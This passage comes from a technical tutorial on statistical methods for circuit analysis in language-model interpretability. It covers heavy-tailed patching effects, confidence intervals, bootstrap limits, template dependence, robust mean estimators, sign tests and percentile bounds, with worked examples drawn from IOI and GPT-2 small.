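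Effect size is also a poor criterion for finding faulty prompts. The prompt with two Josephs would be faulty even if its divergence were tiny, but a trimming rule would then keep it while removing genuine members of a small group. It is better to exclude prompts for a stated reason that applies regardless of their effect size.

The argument for studying extreme effects is that each one is exact, so if the largest share a feature, they may point to a mechanism that the average circuit lacks. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add that a circuit used in a safety guarantee has to work on every input, however rare.

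But an exact number can still describe an artificial intervention. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not confirm an explanation for the docstring failures, and left the mechanism behind the IOI failures to future work. The worst ten of a million pairs will nearly always have something in common, so a suspected pattern needs to be tested on new prompts. For the romantic objects, a researcher could keep the names and the place fixed, replace "kiss" with "drink" in both prompts, and measure the divergence again. If it stays just as high, the object was not the cause. If it falls consistently across many names, prompts with romantic objects are worth reporting separately.

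## What heavy tails do to the mean and its confidence interval

Genuine extreme effects belong in the average effect, but a sample may contain too few or too many of them. A confidence interval is supposed to show how far off this could make the sample mean.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated samples. The usual one is the *t* interval,

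$$\bar S \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar S$ is the mean of *n* per-prompt effects, *s* is their standard deviation and *t* is about 2. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest, that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed around the true average, and that *s* is close to the true standard deviation σ. If the effects themselves are normal and independent, the interval is exact at every sample size. Heavy tails undermine the assumptions about normality and about *s*, while shared templates undermine independence.

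### Three kinds of error bar

Error bars often appear in figures without a definition. The 20 made-up effects used earlier have a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 1.37, so bars of one standard deviation run from −2.07 to 0.67. These bars show how much the effect varies between prompts. The standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, is 0.31, so bars of one standard error run from −1.01 to −0.39. These show how precisely the mean is estimated, but even with normal data they contain the true mean only about 68% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.34 to −0.06. Using four times as many prompts would roughly halve the standard error and the width of the interval, but the standard deviation would stay about the same.

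Without the prompt whose effect is −6.0, the 95% interval would run from −0.70 to −0.14, less than half as wide. A sample that misses an extreme prompt therefore gives a different mean and makes it look more precise.

### How quickly the mean becomes normal

The central limit theorem is the usual reason for trusting the interval when the effects are not normal. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the error of the sample mean divided by $\sigma/\sqrt n$ approaches a standard normal distribution as *n* grows. As Lugosi and Mendelson stress, this result is asymptotic. A researcher cannot use it to determine whether 500 prompts are enough.

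The Berry–Esseen bound does give a figure for each *n*. If *Z* is the standardised error of the mean and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then for every *x*

$$|P(Z\le x)-\Phi(x)| \le \frac{\mathbb{E}|S-\mu|^3}{2\sigma^3\sqrt n}.$$

The numerator contains a third power, so rare large effects increase the bound. The ratio $\mathbb{E}|S-\mu|^3/\sigma^3$ is 1.6 for normally distributed effects and 9.9 for a head that changes the logit difference by 5 on 1% of prompts and by 0 on the rest. With 100 prompts, the bound for this head is 0.49, which guarantees almost nothing about a probability; the actual gap is about 0.24. The bound falls to 0.05 only at around 10,000 prompts.

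Without any assumption beyond finite variance, the best general guarantee for the sample mean comes from Chebyshev's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\bar S-\mu| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}.$$

For δ = 0.05 this is 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a normal mean. For δ = 0.001 it is 32 standard errors, compared with 3.3. The difference matters most to researchers who need many intervals to hold at once, because each interval then needs a very small δ.

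Catoni's *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) showed that Chebyshev's guarantee for the mean can't be improved much, because for every sample size some distribution comes close to its limit. For example, suppose an effect is +100 or −100 logits, with equal probability, on one prompt in 10,000 and zero otherwise. The standard deviation is 1. A sample of 500 prompts has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one of the extreme prompts, and a single one moves the mean by 0.2. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error of 0.2 or more to 5%, just above that 4.9% chance.

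An effect of 100 logits is implausible, and Catoni also showed that the sample mean does much better when the kurtosis (excess kurtosis plus 3) is moderate. Its error then behaves roughly like that of a mean of normal data up to a confidence level of about 1 − 1/*n*, and the long tail shows only above that level. With 500 prompts the threshold would be about 99.8%, so a single 95% interval would be within the range where the error is close to normal.

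### A rare effect that the sample misses

All of these bounds use the true standard deviation, which the researcher has to estimate, and the estimate can be badly wrong. The head that changes the logit difference by 5 on 1% of prompts has a true average effect of 0.05, but a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none that it affects. The measured effects are then all zero, so the sample mean and standard deviation are zero and the *t* interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap gives the same interval because it has only zeros to resample.

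In these samples the mean is off by 0.05, which is an ordinary error because the true standard error is also 0.05. The interval fails because the estimated standard error is zero.

| Prompts | Samples with no affected prompt | *t* intervals that contain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 80% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 93% |

At 300 prompts, all-zero samples account for only a quarter of the failures. Most of the others come from samples with exactly one affected prompt, which occur 15% of the time. For these samples, the *t* interval runs from −0.016 to 0.0495 and narrowly misses the true average, while a percentile bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 0.05 and just include it. With skewed effects like these, a sample that underestimates the mean also tends to underestimate the standard error, so the interval is too short when the estimate is too low.

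A researcher would probably notice an interval of zero width. But if the unaffected prompts have small random effects with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of 100 without any affected prompts would give a mean near zero and an interval of about ±0.02. This looks like a precise measurement of a head that does nothing, even though the true average is about five estimated standard errors from the sample mean.

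These effects are bounded between 0 and 5 and have finite variance, but that isn't enough to make the interval reliable. Robust estimators can't recover the missing information either, because they are computed from the same hundred zeros.

Knowing the bounds on the effect's size in advance would help. If none of 100 prompts shows the effect, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on less than 3% of prompts, because a more common effect would have appeared in at least 95% of such samples. If the effect can't exceed 5 logits and is zero on all other prompts, its mean is below 0.15 logits.

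More general intervals assume only that the effects lie within known bounds. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, review one that is never wider than the mean plus or minus about $1.36R/\sqrt n$, where $R$ is the distance between the bounds. It is valid for every distribution within the bounds, but when the effects are spread evenly between them, it needs almost six times as many observations as the normal interval to reach the same width. They also construct an interval that does not have this disadvantage in large samples.

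The formula gives wide intervals for patching because the known range of effects is so wide. With the illustrative cap of 166 logits in either direction, it gives ±20 logits for 500 prompts. Per-prompt effects on probability differences have a narrower range, from −2 to 2, but the formula still gives ±0.24.

### Why no interval works for every distribution

More prompts solve the problem for this head, but not for heads in general. With 10,000 prompts, a head that matters on one prompt in 10,000 again produces an all-zero sample 37% of the time. Romano and Wolf use this argument to show that the normal and bootstrap intervals have worst-case coverage of zero at every sample size, even if all the data lie between 0 and 1. For each fixed distribution, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

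Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this problem affects confidence intervals for the mean in general. They considered any collection of distributions with finite means in which every real number is the mean of some member and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a procedure gives bounded intervals for even one of these distributions, there are others for which its coverage is arbitrarily close to zero.

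The proof relies on extreme effects so rare that a sample will probably miss them. If a head has an average effect of 0.2, changing its effect to 1,000,000 on one prompt in a million raises the average to 1.2. But a sample of 500 prompts has a 99.95% chance of including none of the changed prompts. An interval that usually excludes 1.2 for the original head will therefore usually exclude it for the altered head, whose true average is 1.2. Since rare extreme effects could move the average to any value, an interval that is right for every distribution would have to include every value.

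Tests fail in the same way. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that without a known bound on some moment, a test of whether the mean is zero can't detect a non-zero mean more often than it raises false alarms.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for data with no limit in either direction, so it does not strictly apply to a model's logit differences, which are bounded. After 500 prompts, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of prompts have effects above the largest one in the sample. With a cap of 166 logits, those prompts could add at most 1 logit to the average. This error is bounded but still large next to an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI.

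KL divergence is an intermediate case because it can't be negative. An unseen extreme value can only raise its mean, so a useful lower limit on the mean is possible. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only non-negative data and allow even infinite variance. A useful upper limit is impossible without further assumptions, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Showing that a component matters therefore requires fewer assumptions than showing that it doesn't.

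Finite variance alone does not rescue the interval. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how much of the variance comes from values common enough to appear in the sample. Writing ξ for the standardised effect (*S* − μ)/σ, they define

$$\alpha=\sup\left\{\gamma\ge 0:\ \mathbb{E}\left[\xi^2\,\mathbf 1\!\left(\xi^2\le \frac{n\gamma}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)\right]\ge\gamma\right\}.$$

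The indicator **1** discards effects too extreme for a sample of size *n* to contain reliably, and α is between 0 and 1. The best possible interval has a length proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n\alpha}},$$

so *n*α takes the place of the sample size.

For the head with the rare effect, an affected prompt has ξ² = 99. With 100 prompts and δ = 0.05, the cut-off can't exceed 33, so the definition excludes the affected prompts. The others contribute only 1% of the variance, so α is 0.01, and the 100 prompts count as only one for judging uncertainty. At 300 prompts, the cut-off can reach 100, which includes the affected prompts, and α jumps to 1. The coverage of the *t* interval shows that the real improvement is more gradual, but the jump comes at the sample size where only 5% of samples contain no affected prompts.

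Hammouda and colleagues also prove that no method can use the data to adapt the interval to α. An interval that is valid when α is small has to be long even when α is large. The researcher therefore has to assume something about how rare an important effect can be, and no statistic computed from the sample can replace that assumption.

One way to limit how heavy the tails can be is to assume that the kurtosis is below a known bound. Under that assumption, *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) constructs confidence intervals for the mean that are valid at every sample size and approach the ordinary interval as *n* grows. For an effect that is constant on a small fraction *p* of prompts and zero elsewhere, the kurtosis is about 1/*p*, so assuming a kurtosis below 20 rules out such effects on fewer than about 5% of prompts. This may be reasonable for a head that moves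 a name in every sentence, but it excludes the specialist heads, active on only a few prompts, that a heavy-tail analysis is meant to find.

### What the bootstrap can and cannot repair

Researchers often use the bootstrap because it does not assume normality. They recompute the mean on thousands of resamples of the original size and take the middle 95% of those means as the interval. The method treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, so it works only if the sample contains the values that most affect the mean in about the right proportions.

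In the sample of 20 effects, the prompt with an effect of −6.0 is missing from 36% of bootstrap resamples, appears once in 38%, and appears two or more times in the rest. Each copy lowers the mean by about 0.28, while resampling the other 19 effects varies it with a standard deviation of only about 0.13. The bootstrap distribution is therefore a series of overlapping humps whose spacing depends on the one extreme value in the sample. A sample whose largest effect was −3.0 or −12.0 would give quite different spacing.

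With a moderate tail, this dependence fades as *n* grows because each prompt has less influence, but with infinite variance it persists. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, studied distributions with infinite variance whose sample means, suitably scaled, still approach a fixed limiting distribution. The bootstrap distribution does not converge to that limit and remains random however large the sample, so two researchers with very large samples from the same population could still get different bootstrap distributions.

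*Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that the bootstrap can work for almost every sequence of samples only if the variance is finite. Drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample makes the bootstrap consistent again, but according to *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* the resulting intervals are much wider.

Ordinary patching effects have finite variance, so these infinite-variance theorems can describe them only over a range of sample sizes. The capped power law from earlier, with index 1.5, would behave like Athreya's case at any realistic sample size, but the measured spreads look much smaller. For an edge whose standard deviation is about half its mean, as was common with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the bootstrap and the *t* interval should both work well with a few hundred independent prompts.

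### Templates and the effective sample size

Prompts in circuit studies are often not independent. For example, a set of 1,000 prompts built from the 15 IOI templates has about 67 prompts per template. If a head has a larger effect in some templates than in others, its effects on two prompts from the same template tend to be similar, so the second prompt adds less information than one from a new template would.

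The within-template correlation *r* measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between template averages. With *m* prompts from each template, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

| Within-template correlation | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 604 | 1,306 |
| 0.1 | 132 | 148 |
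| 0.3 | 48 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |

A correlation of 0.1 reduces 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 130 independent ones. Generating more sentences from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of templates divided by *r*, which is 150 here. The true standard error is 2.75 times what the usual formula gives, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 52% of the time, even if the effects are perfectly normal. Dependence of this size would reduce coverage far more than the heavy tail of the head with the rare effect, whose *t* interval contains the true average 93% of the time with the same number of prompts.

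The value 0.1 is an assumption, but there is good reason to think the correlation is above zero for many components. Wu and colleagues found groups of templates, and an edge that matters in only one group must have effects that differ between templates. Because of these groups, they search for circuits separately within each template when testing circuit stability.

Whether these differences count as sampling error depends on the estimand. If a researcher runs 50 prompts from each template in the earlier example, where the component's effect is 0.2 in nine templates and 3 in the tenth, the mean is 0.48. If the researcher cares only about these ten templates, this mean is exact, because the effect does not vary within any of them. If the templates are meant to represent a wider population of sentences, there are only ten independent observations, and a *t* interval on the ten template averages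 runs from −0.15 to 1.11. Treating all 500 prompts as independent gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.55, which is wrong for both purposes.

The cluster bootstrap also accounts for the templates. The researcher draws whole templates with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each, and computes the mean. If a template is drawn twice, all its prompts count twice. Repeating this many times shows how much the mean would vary with a different set of templates. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's stability using a bootstrap that resamples the input data at least 100 times. If the resampling draws individual prompts, every resample contains nearly the same mix of templates, so the result gives little information about new ones.

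With few templates, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Even if the template averages are normal, its 95% interval is about 12% narrower than the correct *t* interval with 15 templates, and 37% narrower with five. The *t* interval on template averages corrects this but requires those averages to be roughly normal, and 15 values are too few to check that. Neither method accounts for the additional dependence created by names and objects that recur across templates.

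Both methods also treat the templates as a random sample from some population, but researchers usually write them by hand. Wu and colleagues argue that the space of possible templates is effectively unbounded, so it is unclear which population an interval would describe.

Rare effects can also be clustered. Suppose the 1% of prompts on which a head matters all come from one template in a hundred. A study with 15 randomly chosen templates would then miss the effect 86% of the time, however many prompts it used per template.

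## Robust estimates of a single component's effect

A robust estimator is one whose error stays controlled when the data have heavy tails or some corrupted points. If per-prompt effects are symmetric around their average, all the common robust estimators estimate that average. If the effects are skewed, some of these estimators still estimate the average, while others estimate a different quantity.

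### Estimates from twelve prompts

Suppose a researcher patches one head on 12 prompts and gets these effects, in logits:

−0.3, −0.8, −0.2, −0.5, −7.0, −0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −1.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.2.

The mean is −1.00, although 10 of the 12 effects are smaller in magnitude. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values when the number of prompts is even. Here both middle values are −0.4, so the median is −0.4.

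A trimmed mean drops the *k* smallest and *k* largest effects and averages the rest. With *k* = 1, it drops −7.0 and −0.1 and gives −0.49. Setting *k* = 0 gives the ordinary mean, and the largest possible *k* gives the median (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025, *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*). The winsorised mean keeps all 12 effects but replaces each extreme one with the nearest value that trimming would keep. Here it counts −7.0 as −1.2 and −0.1 as −0.2, which gives −0.53.

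Huber's estimator keeps every prompt but limits how much each one can influence the estimate. The ordinary mean is the value θ at which the differences $S_i-\theta$ add up to zero. Huber's estimator solves the same equation after clipping each difference to between −*c* and *c*. With *c* = 0.5, the estimate is −0.48, and the effects −7.0 and −1.2 influence it equally because both differences are clipped to −0.5.

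Catoni used a smooth function in place of the clipping. The estimate is the θ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\alpha(S_i-\theta)\big)=0, \qquad \psi(u)=\ln\left(1+u+\tfrac{u^2}{2}\right) \text{ for } u\ge 0,$$

with $\psi(-u)=-\psi(u)$. Near zero, ψ(*u*) is almost equal to *u*, so ordinary effects count as they do in the mean. Far from zero it grows only logarithmically. One choice for the scale is $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(n\sigma^2)}$, which becomes smaller as prompts are added, so that the function compresses only more and more extreme effects. If the researcher uses the sample variance for σ², α is 0.21 and the estimate is −0.94, close to the mean.

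The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of effects and takes the median of the averages. Twelve effects make 66 pairs, and the median of their averages is −0.45.

Median of means splits the effects into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Three blocks of four, taken in the order above, have means of −0.45, −1.95 and −0.60, so the estimate is −0.60. The extreme effect changes only one block's mean, and making it more extreme would leave the estimate at −0.60.

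| Estimator | Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | −1.00 |
| Catoni | α = 0.21 | −0.94 |
| Median of means | 3 blocks of 4 | −0.60 |
| Winsorised mean | 1 at each end | −0.53 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 at each end | −0.49 |
| Huber | *c* = 0.5 | −0.48 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | – | −0.45 |
| Median | – | −0.40 |

The median of means depends on the order of the prompts, and other orders of the same 12 effects give estimates from −0.30 to −0.78. Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, lists this among the method's practical drawbacks, along with the lack of guidance on how many blocks to use. Orenstein instead draws random weights for the prompts many times, computes a weighted mean each time, and takes the median of these means, which doesn't depend on the order. A formula that approximates this without random draws gives about −0.87 here.

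### The median-of-means guarantee

Lugosi and Mendelson prove a guarantee for the median of means that requires only independent prompts and a finite variance. If *n* prompts form *k* blocks of *m* prompts each, and μ is the true average effect, then

$$P\left(|\hat\mu-\mu|>\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\le e^{-k/8}.$$

With $k=\lceil 8\ln(1/\delta)\rceil$ blocks, the error is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

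with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from rounding.

The proof starts with the mean of a single block, which has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ with probability at most 1/4. The median of the block means can miss by more than this only if at least half of the block means do. The blocks are independent, so the number of block means that miss by this much is at worst binomial with *k* trials and probability 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this number reaches *k*/2 by $e^{-k/8}$.

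For 500 prompts in 25 blocks of 20, the median of means has an error of at most 0.45σ, or ten standard errors of the ordinary mean, with a failure probability δ of at most 4.4%. This bound on δ is loose, since the exact binomial probability of 13 or more bad blocks is only 0.3%. At the same 4.4%, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the ordinary mean is within five standard errors. The median of means has the better guarantee only when δ is below about 0.006. At δ = 0.001 its error is within 15 standard errors, compared with 32 for the mean, and at δ = one in a million it is within 21, compared with 1,000. The median of means therefore has an advantage for researchers who need very high confidence, such as those estimating thousands of effects at once.

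No estimator can do better by more than a constant factor. Lugosi and Mendelson compare two distributions that are zero except with a small probability *p*, when one takes the value *c* and the other −*c*. If *p* is small enough, both often produce a sample of *n* zeros. Given that sample, any estimator must return the same answer for both distributions, and that answer is wrong by at least *pc* for one of them.

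Catoni's estimator has a smaller constant. When the researcher knows σ and tunes α to the confidence level, it guarantees an error within about 2.7 standard errors for 500 prompts at 95% confidence, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary mean of normal data. In Catoni's experiments on samples of 100 to 2,000 from mixtures of two or three normal distributions, such estimators made confidence intervals more than 25% narrower.

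The trimmed mean has a guarantee of the same form if the researcher trims few enough points. In the theorem of Oliveira and colleagues, the number to trim at each end depends on the confidence level and not on the sample size, so for 95% confidence it is five whether the sample has 500 prompts or 50,000. The theorem's constants are too large for practical use, with an error bound of about 41 standard errors at this level. A second result of theirs has much better constants, but its explicit conditions require millions of prompts. A researcher who suspects that some results are faulty should trim more. If up to 1% of 500 effects might be arbitrarily wrong, Oliveira and colleagues' rule is to trim ten at each end.

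All three methods need a confidence level in advance, and a different level gives a different estimate from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this dependence is unavoidable if the researcher assumes only a finite variance. With stronger assumptions about the tails, one choice of blocks can work for a range of levels. The guarantees also contain the true σ, which the researcher does not know, so they don't provide an interval that can be computed from the data. Estimating σ from a sample that misses rare effects is still a problem.

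If the variance is infinite, the median of means still works as long as some moment above the first is finite, but its error shrinks more slowly. For a power law with index 1.5, quadrupling the number of prompts would reduce the error bound by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.

### The average effect and other targets

Catoni distinguishes this problem from classical robust statistics, which assumes that the data lie close to a known family of distributions, often a symmetric one. When a distribution is symmetric, all measures of its centre coincide, so statisticians can replace the mean with any of the others, but without symmetry these measures generally differ.

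Suppose that a head's effects, in absolute value, follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 logit. As the researcher adds prompts, the estimators approach these values:

| Estimator | Value approached |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 |
| Median of means, blocks of 20 | 0.98 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 0.84 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.69 |

With 500 prompts, the median has a standard error of about 0.045, so it lies about seven standard errors below the average effect. Adding prompts would only make it a more precise estimate of 0.69. The median is suitable if the researcher wants to know the effect on a typical prompt, but it would be a mistake to report 0.69 as the average effect.

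The median of means approaches the average as the blocks grow, because the averages of larger blocks are more symmetric and their median is closer to their mean. If the blocks stay at 20 and only their number grows, the estimate converges on 0.98 instead. A trimmed mean also approaches the average if a fixed number of prompts is dropped from each end, such as five, because they make up a smaller share of a larger sample. Dropping 10% from each end always removes the same part of the distribution, so a bias remains under skewness. Huber's estimator also keeps a bias if *c* stays fixed, while Catoni's does not, because its scale changes with the sample size.

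For the typical edge in GPT-2 small, it makes only a moderate difference whether the target is the mean or the median, because the median of any distribution is within one standard deviation of its mean. Méloux and colleagues often found a standard deviation of half the mean with exact patching, which puts the median effect between 50% and 150% of the mean effect. For edges whose standard deviation exceeds the size of the mean, the median can be zero or have the opposite sign.

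Méloux and colleagues suggest that future methods replace the sample mean with robust statistics. If the goal is still to estimate the average effect, that suggests using the median of means, Catoni's estimator or very light trimming. Replacing the mean with the median would also change the quantity being estimated.

When the effects are symmetric, the estimators differ only in precision. Orenstein compares their mean squared errors in large samples. With normal data, the median's error is 57% larger than the mean's, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator's is only 5% larger. With Laplace data, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the mean's error is twice the median's and 1.5 times the Hodges–Lehmann estimator's. For any symmetric distribution, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator's error is at most about 16% larger than the mean's. The estimator stays within bounds if up to 29% of the data are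 arbitrarily wrong, whereas a single wrong value can move the mean anywhere. These are good reasons to use it for measurement errors, but skewed patching effects don't satisfy the symmetry assumption.

### Sums, differences and mixtures

When the effects of several components add, their mean effects also add, but their median effects may not. Suppose three heads act on three prompts. Each head has an effect of −3 on one prompt and no effect on the other two, and each prompt has a different active head. Every head's median effect is zero. If the effects add, the three heads together have an effect of −3 on every prompt, so their combined median is −3. Each head's mean effect is −1, and the three means add up to the combined mean of −3.

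The edge contributions of Wu and colleagues are designed to add up to the total effect, although effects in general do not always add. The average contributions therefore add up to the average total effect, and a researcher can say that an edge accounts for 10% of it. The same statement about medians would have no clear meaning, because the median contributions need not add up to the median total effect.

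Similarly, the median per-prompt effect can differ from the change in the median logit difference. With means the two are equal, so a paper can report either. For example, three prompts might have clean logit differences of 1, 2 and 3 and patched logit differences of 2, 3 and 1. The effects are +1, +1 and −2, so the median effect is +1, but the median logit difference is 2 both before and after patching.

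If a paper gives the average effect in each template, readers can also calculate the average for any mix of templates. The medians for each template are not enough to calculate the pooled median. Suppose one template has effects of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 and another has 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Their medians are 0 and 3, and the pooled median is 2. If the first template instead had only zeros and the second had 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, their medians would still be 0 and 3, but the pooled median would be 0.

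Median-of-means estimates are not exactly additive either, because the median block mean can come from a different block for each component. But they estimate the mean, which is additive, so any discrepancy is estimation error and shrinks as the sample grows.

### When robustness hides a rare effect

The head from the previous section, which changes the logit difference by 5 on 1% of prompts, has a true average effect of 0.05. Suppose a sample of 500 prompts contains five affected ones, the expected number.

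| Estimator | Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 0.050 |
| Catoni | true σ | 0.048 |
| Huber | *c* = 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 at each end | 0 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | – | 0 |
| Median of means | 25 blocks of 20 | 0 |
| Median | – | 0 |

Five affected prompts can fall in at most five of the 25 blocks, so the median of means is zero. The number of affected prompts varies between samples, but the estimate is zero in more than 99.9% of them. It is typically above zero only if a block is more likely than not to contain an affected prompt, which requires at least 69 prompts per block, or 1,725 in all.

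An estimate of zero is consistent with the guarantee. The head's standard deviation σ is about 0.50, ten times its average effect, so the guaranteed error bound with 500 prompts is 0.22, and an estimate of zero is off by only 0.05. Because the bound is proportional to σ, the estimator can miss an effect that is small relative to σ. Getting the bound below 0.05 with 25 blocks would take 9,900 prompts.

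The ordinary mean is more accurate for this head. Its standard error with 500 prompts is 0.022, less than half the error of an estimator that always gives zero. The median of means protects against rare large errors, but here that protection comes with a moderate error almost every time.

This sample contains five measured effects of 5 logits, and the estimator removes them. If they come from a real mechanism rather than a bug, the robust estimate makes the head look irrelevant and gives no sign that anything is missing. Catoni's estimator keeps nearly all of the effect because it compresses extreme values only slightly at this sample size. But it needs a value for σ, and a robust measure of spread would be near zero for this head. Using that measure as σ would make the compression much stronger.

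A large gap between the mean and a robust estimate is a reason to examine the prompts that cause it, but it does not show which estimate is right.

### Shares of prompts

Some statistics, such as the share of prompts whose effect exceeds a threshold of 1 logit, don't depend on how large the extreme effects are. Each effect either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so if the prompts are independent, the number that exceed it follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the tail. If 5 of 500 effects exceed the threshold, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share is 0.3% to 2.3%.

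For the rare-effect head, this interval excludes zero, while the median and the trimmed mean show no effect. A paper could report that the head's effect exceeds 1 logit on about 1% of prompts and averages 5 logits on those prompts. Both numbers are more informative than the average of 0.05 logits over all prompts. The researcher must choose the threshold before looking at the effects, because choosing it afterward to fall just below the largest values would make the interval invalid.

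Shares can also compare two interventions. On 86% of the 1,000 prompt pairs in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing only the IOI circuit. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is about 84% to 88%, and it requires no assumption about the size of the damage.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to selecting components. They delete prompts at random, run a circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if a lower confidence bound on its selection rate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, their default for image models, a component must appear in roughly 97% of the runs. They leave components undecided, and out of the circuit, if they appear too often to exclude but not often enough to include.

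The binomial calculation here covers only the randomness of the deletions. More runs would make the selection rate more precise but would add no new prompts. Anani and colleagues prove that the decisions stay the same after a limited number of additions, removals or substitutions in the dataset. At the default settings for image models that number is one, although larger datasets allow more. Stability under one substitution is much weaker than stability under a fresh sample of prompts.

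### The sign test

The sign test checks whether positive and negative effects are equally common. The researcher first drops any effects of exactly zero. If both signs are equally likely, the number of positive effects among the rest follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. All 12 effects in the first example are negative. If both signs were equally likely, the chance that 12 independent effects would all have the same sign would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

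The *t* interval for the same data runs from −2.22 to 0.22, so it includes zero. The −7.0 effect makes the mean more negative, but it raises the standard error even more. In the sign test, −7.0 counts the same as −0.1.

The sign test and the average effect measure different things, and they can have opposite signs. If a head has an effect of −0.1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the other 10%, the sign test will show that negative effects are more common, but the average effect is +0.41.

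*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses a version of the sign test to check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. For each prompt, the researcher records whether the circuit scores higher than the model. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the prompts, and the test allows a margin of 10 percentage points. The IOI circuit failed, scoring higher on only 24% of prompts, as did the docstring circuit (10%), the Greater-Than circuit (7%), and a circuit for continuing repeated text (3%).

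For IOI, this adds to the published faithfulness of 87% by showing that the circuit's lower average does not come from a few prompts where it did very badly, since it scored no higher than the model on about three quarters of them. But the test does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt would fail completely, while one that was 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. The test also breaks down for a perfect circuit. The two circuits that the paper took from compiled programs had exactly the same scores as their models, so every prompt was a tie.

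### Bounds on percentiles

The same binomial reasoning gives confidence intervals for percentiles, including the median. In the sample of 12, the true median lies outside the range from the third-smallest to the third-largest effect only if at most two effects fall on one side of it. The chance of this is at most 3.9%, so the range from −0.8 to −0.2 is a 96% confidence interval for the median. The interval would be the same if the most extreme effect were −70 instead of −7.

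Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive their upper bound on high percentiles in the same way. Let $x_p$ be the true value below which a fraction *p* of the distribution lies, and choose a safety margin ε. The estimate $\hat x_p$ is the $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$-th smallest of *n* independent measurements. Then, for a continuous distribution,

$$P(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\ n,\ p\big),$$

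where $F_{\text{Binom}}(j;n,p)$ is the probability of at most *j* successes in *n* trials with success probability *p*. A success here is a measurement below $x_p$. The estimate is too low only if at least $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ measurements fall below the true percentile.

This formula gives the earlier figure of 1,049 measurements for the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence. The bound is the 1,044th smallest measurement, which is the sixth largest. It holds if at least six measurements fall in the top 1% of the distribution, and about ten are expected to. Hoeffding's inequality would require 59,915 measurements, so the exact formula saves a lot of computation. A researcher with fewer prompts can use the largest measurement as the bound, which takes only 299 prompts but usually gives a higher value.

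A bound on the 99th percentile puts no limit on the worst 1% of prompts, so it can't replace an estimate of the average when those prompts matter. It also requires independent measurements, and the million mixed pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest conservatively counting them as 1,000 independent measurements. With the same margin, confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile is then about 93%, whereas a million independent pairs would make the bound almost certain.

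## Estimating thousands of effects at once

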